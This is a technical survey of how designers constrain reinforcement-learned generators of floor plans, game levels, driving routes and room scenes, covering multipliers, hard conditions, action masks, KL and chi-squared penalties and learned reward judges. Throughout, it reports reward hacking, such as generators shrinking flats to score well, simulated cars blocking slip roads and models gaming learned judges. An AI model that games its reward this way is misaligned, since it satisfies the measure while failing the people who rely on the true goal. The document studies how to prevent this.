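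They then reversed the usual roles, making closeness to the original model the main goal and turning the two rewards into constraints with the proxy points as targets. In their most successful version, each reward had to equal its target, so its multiplier could be positive or negative. Training raised a reward that was below its target and lowered one that was above it. For a floor plan, an equality constraint on total area would discourage both shrinking and expanding.

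This version and a similar one with minimum targets beat training with fixed weights, even though Moskovitz and colleagues had picked the best fixed weights from ten runs. The equality version also held up better when they trained three times as long. A third version, which maximised the weighted sum of the rewards but capped each one, did less well, which they attribute to unstable training.

When Moskovitz and colleagues lowered the targets by 10 per cent, the model improved quickly but levelled off at a lower evaluation score. When they raised the targets by 10 per cent, the model pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful and also ended up worse. Finding good targets took either several training runs or repeated checks during one run, and both methods needed some access to the true evaluation.

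Moskovitz and colleagues used a smooth function to keep the multipliers within bounds. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeated their method as a comparison and found that this function left multipliers high for too long after the model had met its constraints, so it used simple cut-offs at −1 and 1 instead.

### Multipliers with GRPO

A designer who uses GRPO faces a further complication, because GRPO divides the combined reward by its standard deviation within the group. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that raising one multiplier changes this divisor and so alters the influence of every other term. They normalise the reward and each cost separately before applying the multipliers:

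A = λ_R Z_R − Σₖ λₖ Zₖ.

Z_R is the normalised reward, the Zₖ are the normalised costs, and the weights sum to 1. Each term is normalised separately, as in MO-GRPO and GDPO, and the weights change during training.

They tested it on a driving benchmark with a 3-billion-parameter model that plans a car's route. The main reward covered progress, comfort and similar qualities. The constraints required the car to avoid causing collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the correct direction in 99 per cent of scenes. The overall score in the table is zero for any scene in which the car breaks a safety rule.

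| Training | Stays on drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.661 | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Hand-tuned fixed weights | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Multipliers, normalised together | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 |
| Multipliers, normalised separately | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 |

The fixed-weight rows also use separate normalisation. With equal weights, the car made more progress by leaving the road more often, even though its reward included staying on the road. Multipliers reversed this trade-off. When Girgis and colleagues normalised the terms together, the car missed the target even with the multiplier for staying on the road almost at its maximum. Its progress kept increasing for much of training.

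Even the best GRPO version missed the 99 per cent target by about six points. A multiplier pushes the generator to meet a limit but can't give it the ability to do so. The car also made less progress than before training, a mild example of how a penalty can reward doing little. An older constrained method based on PPO reduced progress further, to 0.721, but scored slightly higher overall on a set of harder, synthetic scenes (0.536 against 0.516).

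In a test on school mathematics problems, Girgis and colleagues rewarded short answers and made correctness a constraint. Their 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7 per cent of the problems correctly, using 257 tokens on average. With GDPO, the model used 127 tokens but answered only 76.8 per cent correctly. The constraint stopped the model from giving shorter answers by getting more of them wrong.

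### The limit remains the designer's choice

With a multiplier, the designer no longer has to choose the weight but still has to choose the limit, which controls much the same trade-off. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports a language model trained to be helpful while keeping a measure of harm below a threshold. With a looser threshold, the model became more helpful and less harmless. The paper uses a threshold of 1.495 because it gave a good balance, and choosing a weight would have required the same kind of judgement. A limit is usually easier to discuss, though, because an architect can have an opinion about how many flats may be undersized, but probably not about whether λ should be 2 or 4.

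The designer also has to know what to constrain. *IR³* (2026) describes a multiplier as an "automatic thermostat" on reward hacking, but it relies on an estimate of how much of the reward comes from hacking, and the designer has to choose a ceiling. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tests a flat penalty for each hack that a checker catches during training, and notes that such methods need some access to the true reward or some knowledge of whether the model is hacking. A multiplier on total area would not penalize the 47-1-1-1 flat, because that flat stays within the limit.

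A multiplier also creates no pressure to reduce violations below the limit. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) derives this for AI agents with spending budgets. When training settles with a multiplier above zero and below its cap, the agent overspends exactly as often as the limit permits. A floor-plan designer who allows 5 per cent of flats to be undersized should therefore expect about 5 per cent to be undersized. If the penalty counts only how many flats fail, some of those could be as small as the original tiny flat. Basing the penalty on the size of the shortfall would give the worst cases more weight, but the limit would still apply to the average, which doesn't help a user who receives one of the undersized flats.

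## Hard conditions and restricted actions

Some rules must never be broken. An architect might tolerate a few undersized flats, but two rooms can't occupy the same piece of floor. For such a rule, a designer can use a hard condition, which gives no reward to a layout that breaks it, or make the violation impossible. An action mask removes invalid choices before the generator can make them, and some ways of drawing a layout can't produce the violation.

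### Zero reward for an invalid layout

A hard condition multiplies the whole reward. If v(y) is 1 for a valid layout and 0 for an invalid one, and s(y) is the score from all the other terms, then

R(y) = v(y) × s(y).

No gain in s can make up for v = 0. A pass-or-fail test doesn't guarantee this on its own. The furniture reward in *Learning an Interior Layout Policy in a Domain Specific Language Action Space* averages five terms, one of which is a pass-or-fail test for furniture in forbidden places, such as the space in front of a door. A wardrobe that blocks a door therefore lowers the reward by only a fifth of its maximum.

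Lara and colleagues use a true hard condition for overlap, so a plan with overlap earns zero. If all four plans for a request overlap, their rewards are equal and provide GRPO with no training signal. If each plan independently has probability p of overlap, this happens with probability p⁴. The table also covers groups of 16 and 64.

| Invalid plans | All 4 invalid | All 16 invalid | All 64 invalid |
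|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 0.5% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 50% | 6% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 90% | 66% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 96% | 85% | 53% |

One valid plan in a group restores most of the signal. For pass-or-fail rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of the update for one prompt depends on √(k(G − k)) / G, where k of the G outputs pass. In a group of four, this is 0.43 with one valid plan and 0.5 with two. With no valid plans it is zero, and only a KL penalty still acts on the generator, as *Beyond Variance* (2026) points out. That penalty pulls the generator back towards the reference model, which may be the source of the invalid plans.

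The 26 per cent in the first row is the trained floor-plan generator's overlap rate on eight-room requests, so the formula predicts that only one group in 200 would be wasted. The true figure must be far higher, because the failures are concentrated on certain requests. All ten sampled plans overlapped for 13 per cent of these eight-room requests, so at least 13 per cent of groups of four would be wasted, all on requests where the generator most needs to improve. The same reasoning gives at least 37 per cent for the supervised model, before reinforcement learning. Lara and colleagues sampled a little more randomly in training than in these tests, so the training figures may differ.

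*Don't Waste Mistakes* (Feng, Jain and colleagues, 2025) measured the same waste in mathematics training, where the model gave a group of 16 answers to each question. Early in training, nearly 45 per cent of groups contained no correct answer, and about 35 per cent still contained none at the end. The model probably failed almost always on some questions and succeeded often on others. If every question were equally hard, the early figure would mean that 95 per cent of all answers were wrong.

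A hard condition therefore needs a starting model that already produces valid layouts fairly often. When Lara and colleagues gave their model three examples and no fine-tuning, the best of ten plans had overlapping rooms for at least half the requests at every room count. Reinforcement learning from that model would have wasted at least half its groups. Supervised fine-tuning on real plans cut the share of these failed requests to 12 per cent for five-room flats.

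Each extra condition also raises p, the probability that a plan is rejected. Suppose five independent hard conditions each reject 20 per cent of plans. Together they reject 67 per cent, so all the plans are invalid in 20 per cent of groups of four, compared with 0.2 per cent under a single condition. A designer can reduce this problem by adding each new condition only after the generator reliably meets the earlier ones.

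Other remedies change the training method. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several, including DAPO, which detects groups with identical rewards and samples again. This keeps uninformative groups out of the update, but it helps little when almost every plan for a request fails. Feng and colleagues instead vary the rewards for wrong answers, deducting the most from those the model was most confident about. Their method beat ordinary GRPO on a mathematics benchmark, with the largest gains on hard questions. For floor plans, a program can directly measure which failed plan is closest to being right, which the model's confidence doesn't show.

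### When a bad plan wins by default

A hard condition can also reinforce a plan that is valid but bad. Under the final floor-plan reward, the flat shrunk to a tenth of its size earns about 0.505. If the other three plans in its group are full-size but have small overlaps, they earn 0, and the tiny flat gets an advantage of 1.73, the highest possible in a group of four. If one of those three plans is instead sound and earns 0.95, it gets an advantage of 1.48, but the tiny flat still gets 0.36, so the update makes both more likely.

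The area term in the reward doesn't prevent this, because it acts only on plans that pass the overlap test. If the generator rarely draws full-size plans without overlaps, few full-size plans outscore a collapsed one. A designer can prevent this by making area part of the hard condition, so that collapsed plans also earn zero, but groups in which every plan is invalid then become more common.

### Grading the invalid layouts

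If all invalid output earns zero reward, a plan with a one-centimetre overlap scores the same as unreadable text. In the eight-room plans that Lara and colleagues sampled once per request, the overlapped area averaged about 1 per cent of the floor, so some of the plans that would earn zero were probably close to valid.

A reward can score every invalid layout below every valid one and still rank the invalid ones, as the furniture reward in *iADD* (2026) does. For each pair of objects on the floor, a program measures how deeply their boxes overlap along each of the three axes and takes the smallest value. P is the sum of these values over all pairs, and the reward is 1 when P = 0 and −P otherwise. Suppose all four layouts in a group are invalid, with total overlap depths of 5, 20, 40 and 55 centimetres. Under a plain hard condition, all four would get the same reward, so GRPO would give each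 an advantage of zero. With the *iADD* reward, measured in metres, their advantages would be about 1.3, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.3.

This repair has a weakness when the generator can resize the objects it places. Two rooms that overlap by 50 centimetres give a reward of −0.5. If the whole plan shrinks to a tenth of its size, the overlap is 5 centimetres and the reward rises to −0.05, so the slope intended to separate the rooms also rewards shrinking them. Dividing the overlap depth by the width of the smaller room would remove this incentive. The problem is less serious for furniture if its size is fixed.

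*RenoLayout* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts violations instead of measuring their severity. The system renovates and furnishes existing homes, and its validity score is max(0, 1 − e/10), where e is the number of violations. A home with one violation scores 0.9, and a home with ten or more scores zero. When the system ranks candidate designs for training, validity has a weight of 0.8 and following the instructions has a weight of 0.2. One extra violation therefore lowers the ranking score by 0.08, as much as failing to carry out 40 per cent of the requested changes. This penalty is large, but a design with a collision can still outrank one without.

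A tolerance solves part of the problem more simply. Zhen and colleagues count two objects as colliding only if their shared volume exceeds a small threshold, so a rounding error in a coordinate doesn't make a good layout fail.

### Removing invalid choices

An action mask works inside the generator, where a neural network gives every possible action a score at each step and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The mask replaces the score of each invalid action with a huge negative number, so its probability becomes practically zero. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example in which four actions each have a probability of 0.25, and masking one raises the other three to 0.33. Training then does not change the masked action's score, and Huang and Ontañón prove that the resulting update is still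 a valid policy gradient, the kind of update that raises average reward.

They compared masks with penalties in a simple strategy game in which workers harvest resources. On the largest map, a random choice of unit is valid about once in 300 attempts. They tried penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per invalid action and trained each version four times. The table shows the average scores. A score of 40 means the agent completed the task.

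| Map size | Mask | Best penalty | Penalty of 1 | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 17.4 |

Penalties worked only on the smallest map. On larger maps, the agent rarely found a reward to learn from, and the heaviest penalty discouraged it from exploring at all. The last column shows that the agent trained with a mask had not learned the rule. Without the mask, it chose an invalid unit about 150 times in a 200-step game on the largest map. A designer who trains with a mask should therefore keep it in the finished product.

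Masking invalid JSON is fairly easy for a floor-plan generator that writes text, because a program can check each symbol against the format. Overlap is harder to mask because it depends on whole polygons. A corner that causes no overlap when the generator writes it may make one unavoidable three corners later.

### Game levels built one tile at a time

Masks suit tile-based game levels better, because the generator makes one small choice at a time. The usual framework for training such generators is *PCGRL* (Khalifa, Bontrager and colleagues, 2020). The agent starts with a grid of random tiles and changes them one by one. After each change, a program rewards the agent for moving the level closer to its goal and penalizes it for moving the level further away. The agent learns without human-made levels.

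Khalifa and colleagues tested it on three tasks. In a maze, the agent had to connect all the empty spaces and lengthen the longest route by at least 20 tiles. In a simplified Zelda dungeon, it had to place one player, one key and one door, with a route of at least 16 steps from the player to the key and then the door. In Sokoban, a crate-pushing puzzle, a solver had to find a solution of at least 18 steps.

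Training also limited the agent to changing 20 per cent of the tiles in each level. With unlimited changes, an agent could ignore the random starting level and build the same optimal level every time, a form of mode collapse. The cap forces it to work with the level it receives. With the cap lifted after training, the agents still changed only about 16 to 39 per cent of the tiles on average, depending on the task and how freely they could choose where to build.

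The cap limits how many tiles the agent can change, but the agent can still put any tile anywhere. With no limit on changes, 68 to 88 per cent of the levels produced by the three kinds of Sokoban agent were solvable, but many of the puzzles were too easy to meet the 18-step goal. The reward has no term for appearance, and levels from such generators often look like scattered debris.

### A mask learned from human levels

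*Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators* (Bhaumik, Togelius and colleagues, 2026) uses a mask to address the appearance of levels for Lode Runner, a 1983 platform game in which the player collects gold by walking, climbing ladders and crossing ropes. The mask comes from Wave Function Collapse, a tile-filling algorithm that learns from example levels which small patterns appear next to each other.

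The combined generator builds a level as follows.

1. The algorithm cuts the example levels into 3 × 3 patterns and records which patterns can be neighbours in each of the four directions.
2. It starts with an empty grid where every pattern is possible in every cell, then places the player at random.
3. It selects the cell with the fewest remaining options.
4. The trained agent chooses one of those options. A mask hides all the others.
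5. The algorithm removes any pattern that would now conflict with a neighbour, and returns to step 3.

Ordinary Wave Function Collapse follows the same steps but picks patterns according to how often they occur in the examples. The agent instead learns to pick patterns that make the level playable. Its reward rises when more gold becomes reachable and falls when less is reachable. The reward also encourages the agent to include at least four pieces of gold.

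The process can still fail, because choices that are valid when the agent makes them can leave a later cell with no options. When this happens, Bhaumik and colleagues end the level and subtract 20 from the reward, so the agent still has to learn from a penalty to avoid dead ends. Another solution, which they didn't use, would be to let the algorithm undo its last few choices.

PCGRL on its own produced playable levels 15 per cent of the time, and they looked messy. Wave Function Collapse on its own produced attractive levels, but fewer than 2 per cent were playable. With the best settings, the combined generator produced mostly playable levels that resembled the examples.

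Bhaumik and colleagues compared 12 combinations of settings, training five models for each, and found large differences in the results. The best results came from three similar example levels, with patterns that occur only once removed. Removing those patterns cut the agent's options from 645 to 177, but the remaining ones fitted together more easily, with an average of 5.03 possible neighbours instead of 4.80. With three very different example levels, the same step reduced the average from 4.06 to 3.67. Few patterns from one style could sit beside patterns from another. When training also began from partly filled grids, this combination ran into more dead ends than any other. Removing rare patterns also made the generated levels less varied.

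The playability figures depend on a simplified test. A program searches for gold the player can reach, but it ignores enemies, the order in which the player collects the gold, and digging, which is one of the game's main moves. Only 22.67 per cent of the original, professionally designed Lode Runner levels pass, and the test could accept a level in which enemies make the gold impossible to collect. The test is another partial reward, and Bhaumik and colleagues expect the agent to avoid patterns that require digging. A generator could therefore score 100 per cent without ever producing the kind of puzzle that made the game popular.

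Eighteen people, most of them frequent game players, also compared pictures of levels from four generators. PCGRL's levels came out ahead only on the question about repetitive patterns. They were more playable than the levels from Wave Function Collapse, but people didn't find them so. Of the two combined generators, only the one with the best playability beat Wave Function Collapse on how playable its levels looked. Each person made only five comparisons, so small differences mean little, but the survey suggests that people can't judge playability from a picture.

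### Walls that cannot make rooms overlap

A floor plan generator can apply this approach by dividing a fixed outline with walls instead of placing rooms. *Illuminating Spaces Deep Reinforcement Learning and Laser-Wall Partitioning for Architectural Layout Generation* (Kakooee and Dillenburger, 2025) uses short walls, each with two segments that are in line or at a right angle. Each segment emits an imaginary beam that continues until it meets the outline, another wall or another beam, and the enclosed regions become the rooms. The agent starts with randomly placed walls and improves the plan by moving or rotating one wall at a time.

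Rooms made in this way can't overlap, and their areas always add up to the area of the outline, so the whole flat can't shrink. This rules out the simplest form of geometric collapse without needing an area term in the reward. Everything else depends on the reward. Kakooee and Dillenburger describe wall collisions and a blocked entrance as hard constraints, but they only subtract reward when these occur. The areas, proportions and connections of the rooms also affect the score.

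They trained a separate agent for each of six requests, which ranged from four to nine rooms. Average errors in area and proportion were below 5 per cent, and the plans included 70 of the 72 required links from rooms to the living room or an outside wall. However, their limit on proportions allows a room to be six times as long as it is wide. A 10-square-metre bedroom could be 7.7 metres long and 1.3 metres wide, well below the 2.1-metre minimum in the US model code. They leave limits on width and length to future work.

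A restricted set of actions can also exclude good plans, whatever the reward. The agents missed many of the required connections when they could use only straight walls, but made all of them with only angled walls. An older method, rectangular dissection, repeatedly cuts a rectangle in two. It can't make L-shaped rooms, and every plan it makes has at least one wall running from one side to the other.

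The same researchers' earlier system, in *Design Process is a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2022), enforces more rules. If a new wall creates a room whose area is too far from the request, the program removes the wall, subtracts 1 from the reward and lets the agent try again. In half of the test requests, it does the same for rooms that are too long and narrow. The agent finishes only when every room passes, and its final reward then depends on the number of missing connections. This reverses the priorities of the generator that shrank its rooms, because room size is now compulsory and the agent optimises connectivity.

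The table applies three rules to some of the bad layouts for a four-room flat. "Allowed" means the rule doesn't prevent the layout, though other parts of the reward may discourage it.

| Layout | Zero reward for overlap | Walls in a fixed outline | Walls with area and proportion limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms share floor space | Earns zero | Impossible | Impossible |
| Whole flat shrinks to a tenth of its size | Allowed | Impossible | Impossible |
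| Rooms of 47, 1, 1 and 1 square metres | Allowed | Allowed | Rejected |
| Bedroom is a long, narrow strip | Allowed | Allowed | Rejected |
| Bathroom opens only off the bedroom | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Kitchen has no outside wall | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The faults in the last two rows occur in plans with valid geometry. Abouagour and Garyfallidis (2025) compared their floor-plan generator, GFLAN, with WallPlan, an earlier model that draws a plan wall by wall. Across 490 test outlines, WallPlan's plans had 65 adjacency errors and GFLAN's had 4. The comparison somewhat favours GFLAN, because they chose the measures and their model also received the number of rooms. One WallPlan layout put a balcony inside the flat and left the kitchen without a window. The windowless kitchen broke none of the rules about how walls fit together. Preventing it would take another rule, which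 would either make more plans invalid or leave the generator fewer ways to build one.

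## Keeping the generator close to real layouts and human judgement

Training data can teach a generator many requirements that nobody has written as rules. Architects rarely draw a kitchen without a window, so a generator that imitates real homes will mostly avoid that fault. The final reward that Lara and colleagues used scored only connections and total area, so the 47-1-1-1 flat could have received the maximum score. Yet the average error in each room's area stayed between 10 and 12 per cent, so the generator must have learned to match the requested room sizes from real plans.

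Reinforcement learning can erase what a generator learned from data, so designers try to keep the generator close to the reference model, most often with a KL penalty.

### What a KL penalty allows

Let π₀ be the reference model, π the generator in training and β the penalty's coefficient. For each request, training tries to maximise

E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y)).

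At the optimum, moving a little probability from one plan to another gains nothing. This means that r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) has the same value for every plan, and solving for π gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each plan keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call this exponential tilting.

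If one plan's reward is Δ higher than another's, the optimal generator multiplies the reference model's odds of drawing the first rather than the second by exp(Δ / β). With β at 0.04, the coefficient in the floor-plan experiment, an advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 12 and an advantage of 0.5 by about 270,000. Suppose the reference model draws one tiny flat for every million full-size ones. If the tiny flat's reward is 0.5 higher, the optimal generator draws about 27 tiny flats for every 100 full-size ones.

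When a tiny flat and a full-size flat both earn 1, the factor is the same for both, so the tiny flat stays as rare as it was. The penalty therefore favours realistic plans when rewards are equal. How well it works otherwise depends on what the generator can learn. Suppose again that 1 per cent of plans have small rooms, and that small-room plans get every connection right 90 per cent of the time and full-size plans 60 per cent. A generator that can learn to avoid every wrong plan ends up with small rooms in only 1.5 per cent of its plans. If it can change only how often it draws each kind, and not its success rate with either, that share reaches 95 per cent under the same penalty. The risk of small rooms is therefore greatest for requests where the generator can't find a good full-size plan.

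GRPO makes these figures unreliable in practice because it divides the rewards by their standard deviation within the group. If that standard deviation is 0.25, a difference of 0.1 becomes 0.4, and the factor rises from 12 to about 22,000. Rewards between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the division at least doubles every difference and makes the penalty at most half as strong. The standard deviation also varies between requests and changes during training, so no single value of β describes the whole run. (The objective that Lara and colleagues print has no KL term at all, although their settings include the coefficient.)

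The optimum describes where training would end if it ran long enough, but the version they kept usually came from step 100. Short training may have restrained their generator more than the penalty did. In the simplified training, where the ratio of small-room to full-size plans grows by half each round, small-room plans make up only 7 per cent after five rounds, even with no penalty, and need between 18 and 19 rounds to reach 95 per cent. Stopping early is an unreliable safeguard, though, because the generator that shrank its rooms did so quickly. As another restraint, Jiang and colleagues rejected saved versions whose FID or Compatibility exceeded a limit.

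### When staying close protects the true goal

*Correlated Proxies* gives conditions under which a generator that stays near its reference model can't do worse than it. The reward must have a positive correlation, r, with the true value of the reference model's own outputs. The trained generator must also never produce an output that the reference model could not. If V and R are the average true value and average reward, then

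(V(π) − V(π₀)) / σ_V ≥ (1/r) × [(R(π) − R(π₀)) / σ_R − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

Here σ_V and σ_R are the standard deviations of value and reward among the reference model's outputs. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of π(y) / π₀(y) − 1 over the trained generator's outputs. The right-hand side is a lower bound on the improvement. If it is above zero, the generator has improved on the reference model, even though nobody has measured the true value.

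Suppose the reference model's plans average a reward of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and one plan in five has perfect connections. A generator trained to draw only those perfect plans, in their original proportions, raises its average reward by 1.6 standard deviations, with χ² equal to 4. If r is 0.7, the theorem guarantees that the true value rises by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If r is 0.5, the theorem's lower bound is negative, so an improvement is not guaranteed. Shao's results for House-GAN++ suggest that r could be even lower for floor plans.

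The collapsed flat only barely satisfies the condition about possible outputs. A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so the reference model could draw a tiny flat. Suppose it does so once in a million plans. A generator that draws only tiny flats then has a χ² of about a million, and with r at 0.5 the lower limit is about −1,700 standard deviations. The actual loss need not be that large, but a limit this low offers no protection. The correlation doesn't help either, because it describes the plans that the reference model commonly draws, which hardly ever include tiny flats.

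The paper proposes subtracting σ_R √(1 − r²) √χ² from the reward instead of a KL penalty. The next table compares the two penalties for a generator that draws tiny flats more often than the reference model but otherwise behaves like it. Tiny flats receive a reward of 1, and the other plans still average 0.6. The comparison uses r = 0.5 and β = 0.04.

| Share of tiny flats | Gain in average reward | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
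|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004 | 0.003 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 0.040 | 0.042 | 22 |
| 100% | 0.400 | 0.553 | 217 |

The KL penalty prevents complete collapse here, but the generator still gains by drawing a tiny flat once in a hundred plans, ten thousand times as often as before. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more common an output has become, so the penalty is small when a very rare output becomes merely uncommon. Under the chi-squared penalty, any increase in tiny flats adds more penalty than reward. This penalty would discourage an equally rare but excellent plan just as strongly, since it depends only on how unusual the plan is.

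A designer also cannot always find an improvement that the theorem will certify. The paper constructs cases where some policy is better by both the reward and the true value, but no policy has a lower limit above zero. Maximising the limit is still safe, because staying at the reference model gives a limit of exactly zero.

The paper's experiments used tasks with a known true reward. In the traffic task, for example, the self-driving cars were rewarded for the average speed of all vehicles, but the true goal was short journeys. Without a restraint, the cars blocked the slip roads so that motorway traffic could move faster. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and each column has its own scale.

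| Training | Traffic | Blood glucose | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No restraint | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on each action | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on each action | −1.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | Same as row above |

In the glucose task, where a program gives insulin to simulated patients, the penalty had to cover the situations the program reached as well as its actions, because slightly smaller doses added up to dangerous glucose levels. The distinction between actions and situations disappears for a model that writes a complete answer to a single request, such as a floor plan in text. It could matter for a generator that moves one wall at a time, because many small changes can lead to a very unusual flat.

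These results somewhat overstate how well every method would work in practice. Each row with a penalty uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a designer who can't measure the true reward would have no way to know which strength that is.

### When a KL penalty fails

Kwa and colleagues describe a failure in which the generator's reward rises without limit while its outputs remain no better than the reference model's. They treat the reward U as the sum of the true value V and an error X. The failure is possible if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

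For example, suppose the reference model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. If the generator raises that to once in a hundred, its average reward goes up by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.15. Producing rewards above a million once in 100,000 outputs also adds at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.0003. A KL penalty can't prevent this at any fixed β, because the generator can get the same gain with ever smaller divergence by aiming for higher, rarer rewards. If the extreme rewards are all errors, the gain doesn't benefit the user.

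The connectivity reward can't fail in this way because it never exceeds 1, and Kwa and colleagues list a bounded reward as one way to rule the problem out. Designers can lose this protection by accident, for example by rewarding correct connections per square metre. The 50-square-metre flat with three connections would then earn 0.06. Shrinking its length and width to a tenth would raise the reward to 6, and doing so again would raise it to 600.

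They also warn that limiting a reward can distort it. A program that trades shares, for instance, would get no extra reward for very large gains and no extra penalty for very large losses. A limit does not distort a connectivity reward in this way, because no plan can do better than match the request exactly.

The paper's more encouraging theorem is that relaxing the KL penalty makes the true value grow without limit if neither the value nor the error is heavy-tailed and three other conditions hold. The value must have no upper limit, the reward must vary continuously, and the error must be independent of the value. The floor-plan case meets none of the three. A flat's value has an upper limit, and the connectivity reward moves in steps. Most seriously, the error depends on the value. Among plans with perfect connections, the error is largest where the value is lowest. A sound flat with a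 reward of 1 and a value of 1 has no error, while a tiny flat with the same reward and a value of 0 has an error of 1.

Weaker versions of the independence condition are not enough. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the error averages zero at every level of value and has no heavy tail, but varies only among mediocre outputs. Selecting for ever higher rewards then yields mediocre outputs, because high scores come more often from favourable errors than from real quality. The collapsed flat is therefore safe from the catastrophic failure, but the theorem does not guarantee that its value will improve.

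The researchers looked for heavy tails in two learned reward models for chatbots and mostly found none. They also searched for text to which the larger model would wrongly give a high reward. Putting the best text they found into 1 per cent of answers would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect learned rewards has worked as well as it has.

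### Training fewer steps of a diffusion model

A designer can also restrain a generator by leaving part of it unchanged. *iADD* does this with diffusion models, which start with random noise and gradually remove it to produce a picture or a furnished room. Generation takes 20 steps, and training at first changes how the model behaves at only five of them, then at 10, 15 and finally all 20.

The paper argues that each retrained step narrows the range of possible outputs, so retraining fewer steps preserves more variety. It also argues for including early steps, which most influence the overall arrangement, whereas an earlier method, B²-DiffuRL, concentrated on late steps. During training, *iADD* follows several unfinished versions of each output at once, drops those that seem likely to earn a low reward and copies the promising ones.

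One of its two room-scene rewards is for a bedroom with a TV stand facing the bed. The reward has one term for the distance between them and another for whether the bed points towards the stand. A scene loses 5 points if either is missing. The formula doesn't measure which way the stand faces, so a scene with the television turned to the wall can get the maximum reward. It also leaves out collisions, which makes it a useful test of how training affects a constraint that the reward doesn't measure. The table compares the trained models at the same average reward. DDPO is a standard method that retrains every step.

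| Model | Objects that collide |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.9% |
| DDPO | 63.4% |
| B²-DiffuRL | 64.1% |
| *iADD* | 59.2% |

All three methods made collisions more common, though the increase with *iADD* was only a little over half that with DDPO. The original model already scored poorly on this measure, but the test compares the boxes around objects and would probably count a chair tucked under a desk as a collision. The mix of furniture moved much closer to that of real rooms with the requested arrangement, as the divergence between them fell from 30.5 to 6.1 per cent.

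The evidence about variety comes from image generation, not room layouts. Across three sets of prompts, *iADD* raised the prompt-matching score from 0.327 to 0.355, while a score for quality and variety fell from 1.351 to 1.324. On prompts about animals, combining the method with GRPO raised the prompt-matching score further, from 0.383 to 0.413, and lowered the quality and variety score by less, from 1.304 to 1.294. A version with an added KL penalty was less prone to reward hacking but performed worse overall.

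The method needed 7.4 GPU-hours to reach a reward that DDPO reached in 2.6. Its gains in room scenes were also limited, because a half-finished room is too noisy to show reliably where the furniture will stand or how large it will be.

### Learning a reward from architects

A generator that stays close to real plans also reproduces their faults. Yin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *FloorPlan-LLaMa*, asked architectural experts to rate 14,000 plans from RPLAN and 10,000 from five generators. They sorted the plans into 165 categories by the rooms they contained, and 63 per cent of the categories scored below 5 out of 10. Some plans had a large kitchen and three bathrooms but no living room. Others had a bedroom too small for a bed, or one that could be reached only through the kitchen and bathroom.

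Twenty-five experts gave the ratings, five for each plan, and four others checked the work. They scored function, the flow of people through the home, and overall quality. Yin and colleagues then trained a model to predict which of two plans the experts preferred. If the model gives the plans scores S₁ and S₂, the predicted probability that the first is better is

exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)).

This learned judge then supplied the reward for training a floor-plan generator with PPO. The table gives results before and after training, for requests that specify a category of rooms and for requests in ordinary sentences.

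| Measure | Category requests | Text requests |
|---|---|---|
| Function | 6.27 → 7.18 | 7.08 → 7.30 |
| Flow | 5.91 → 6.53 | 7.02 → 7.15 |
| Overall quality | 6.31 → 6.62 | 7.08 → 7.25 |
| FID | 15.92 → 16.72 | 15.43 → 16.73 |

The first three measures come from the same judge that supplied the reward, so their rise shows only that the generator learned to score well with that judge. FID got slightly worse, which could be a sign of gaming, or a good result if the generator moved away from bad plans in the data.

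A separate human test gives better evidence. Eight doctoral students in architecture and five professional architects, none of whom had rated the original plans, scored 150 sets of plans from different generators. The generator trained on the learned reward received the highest average score and won the most comparisons. The original experts' preferences therefore carried over to people whose ratings were not used to train the judge.

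Yin and colleagues chose a learned judge over fixed rules because homes have no single best design and needs differ between regions and people. A judge can combine room shape, privacy and convenient routes without a designer writing a formula for each. But they note that the ratings don't fully capture structural feasibility or energy use, and that complex building codes remain difficult.

A generator can also over-optimise a learned judge. In the language-model test from *Correlated Proxies*, the training reward came from a small learned judge and the "true" reward from a larger, more robust one. With no restraint on training, the larger judge's score fell from 16.37 to 9.16. The researchers didn't train on the larger judge because they found that a model could game it too.

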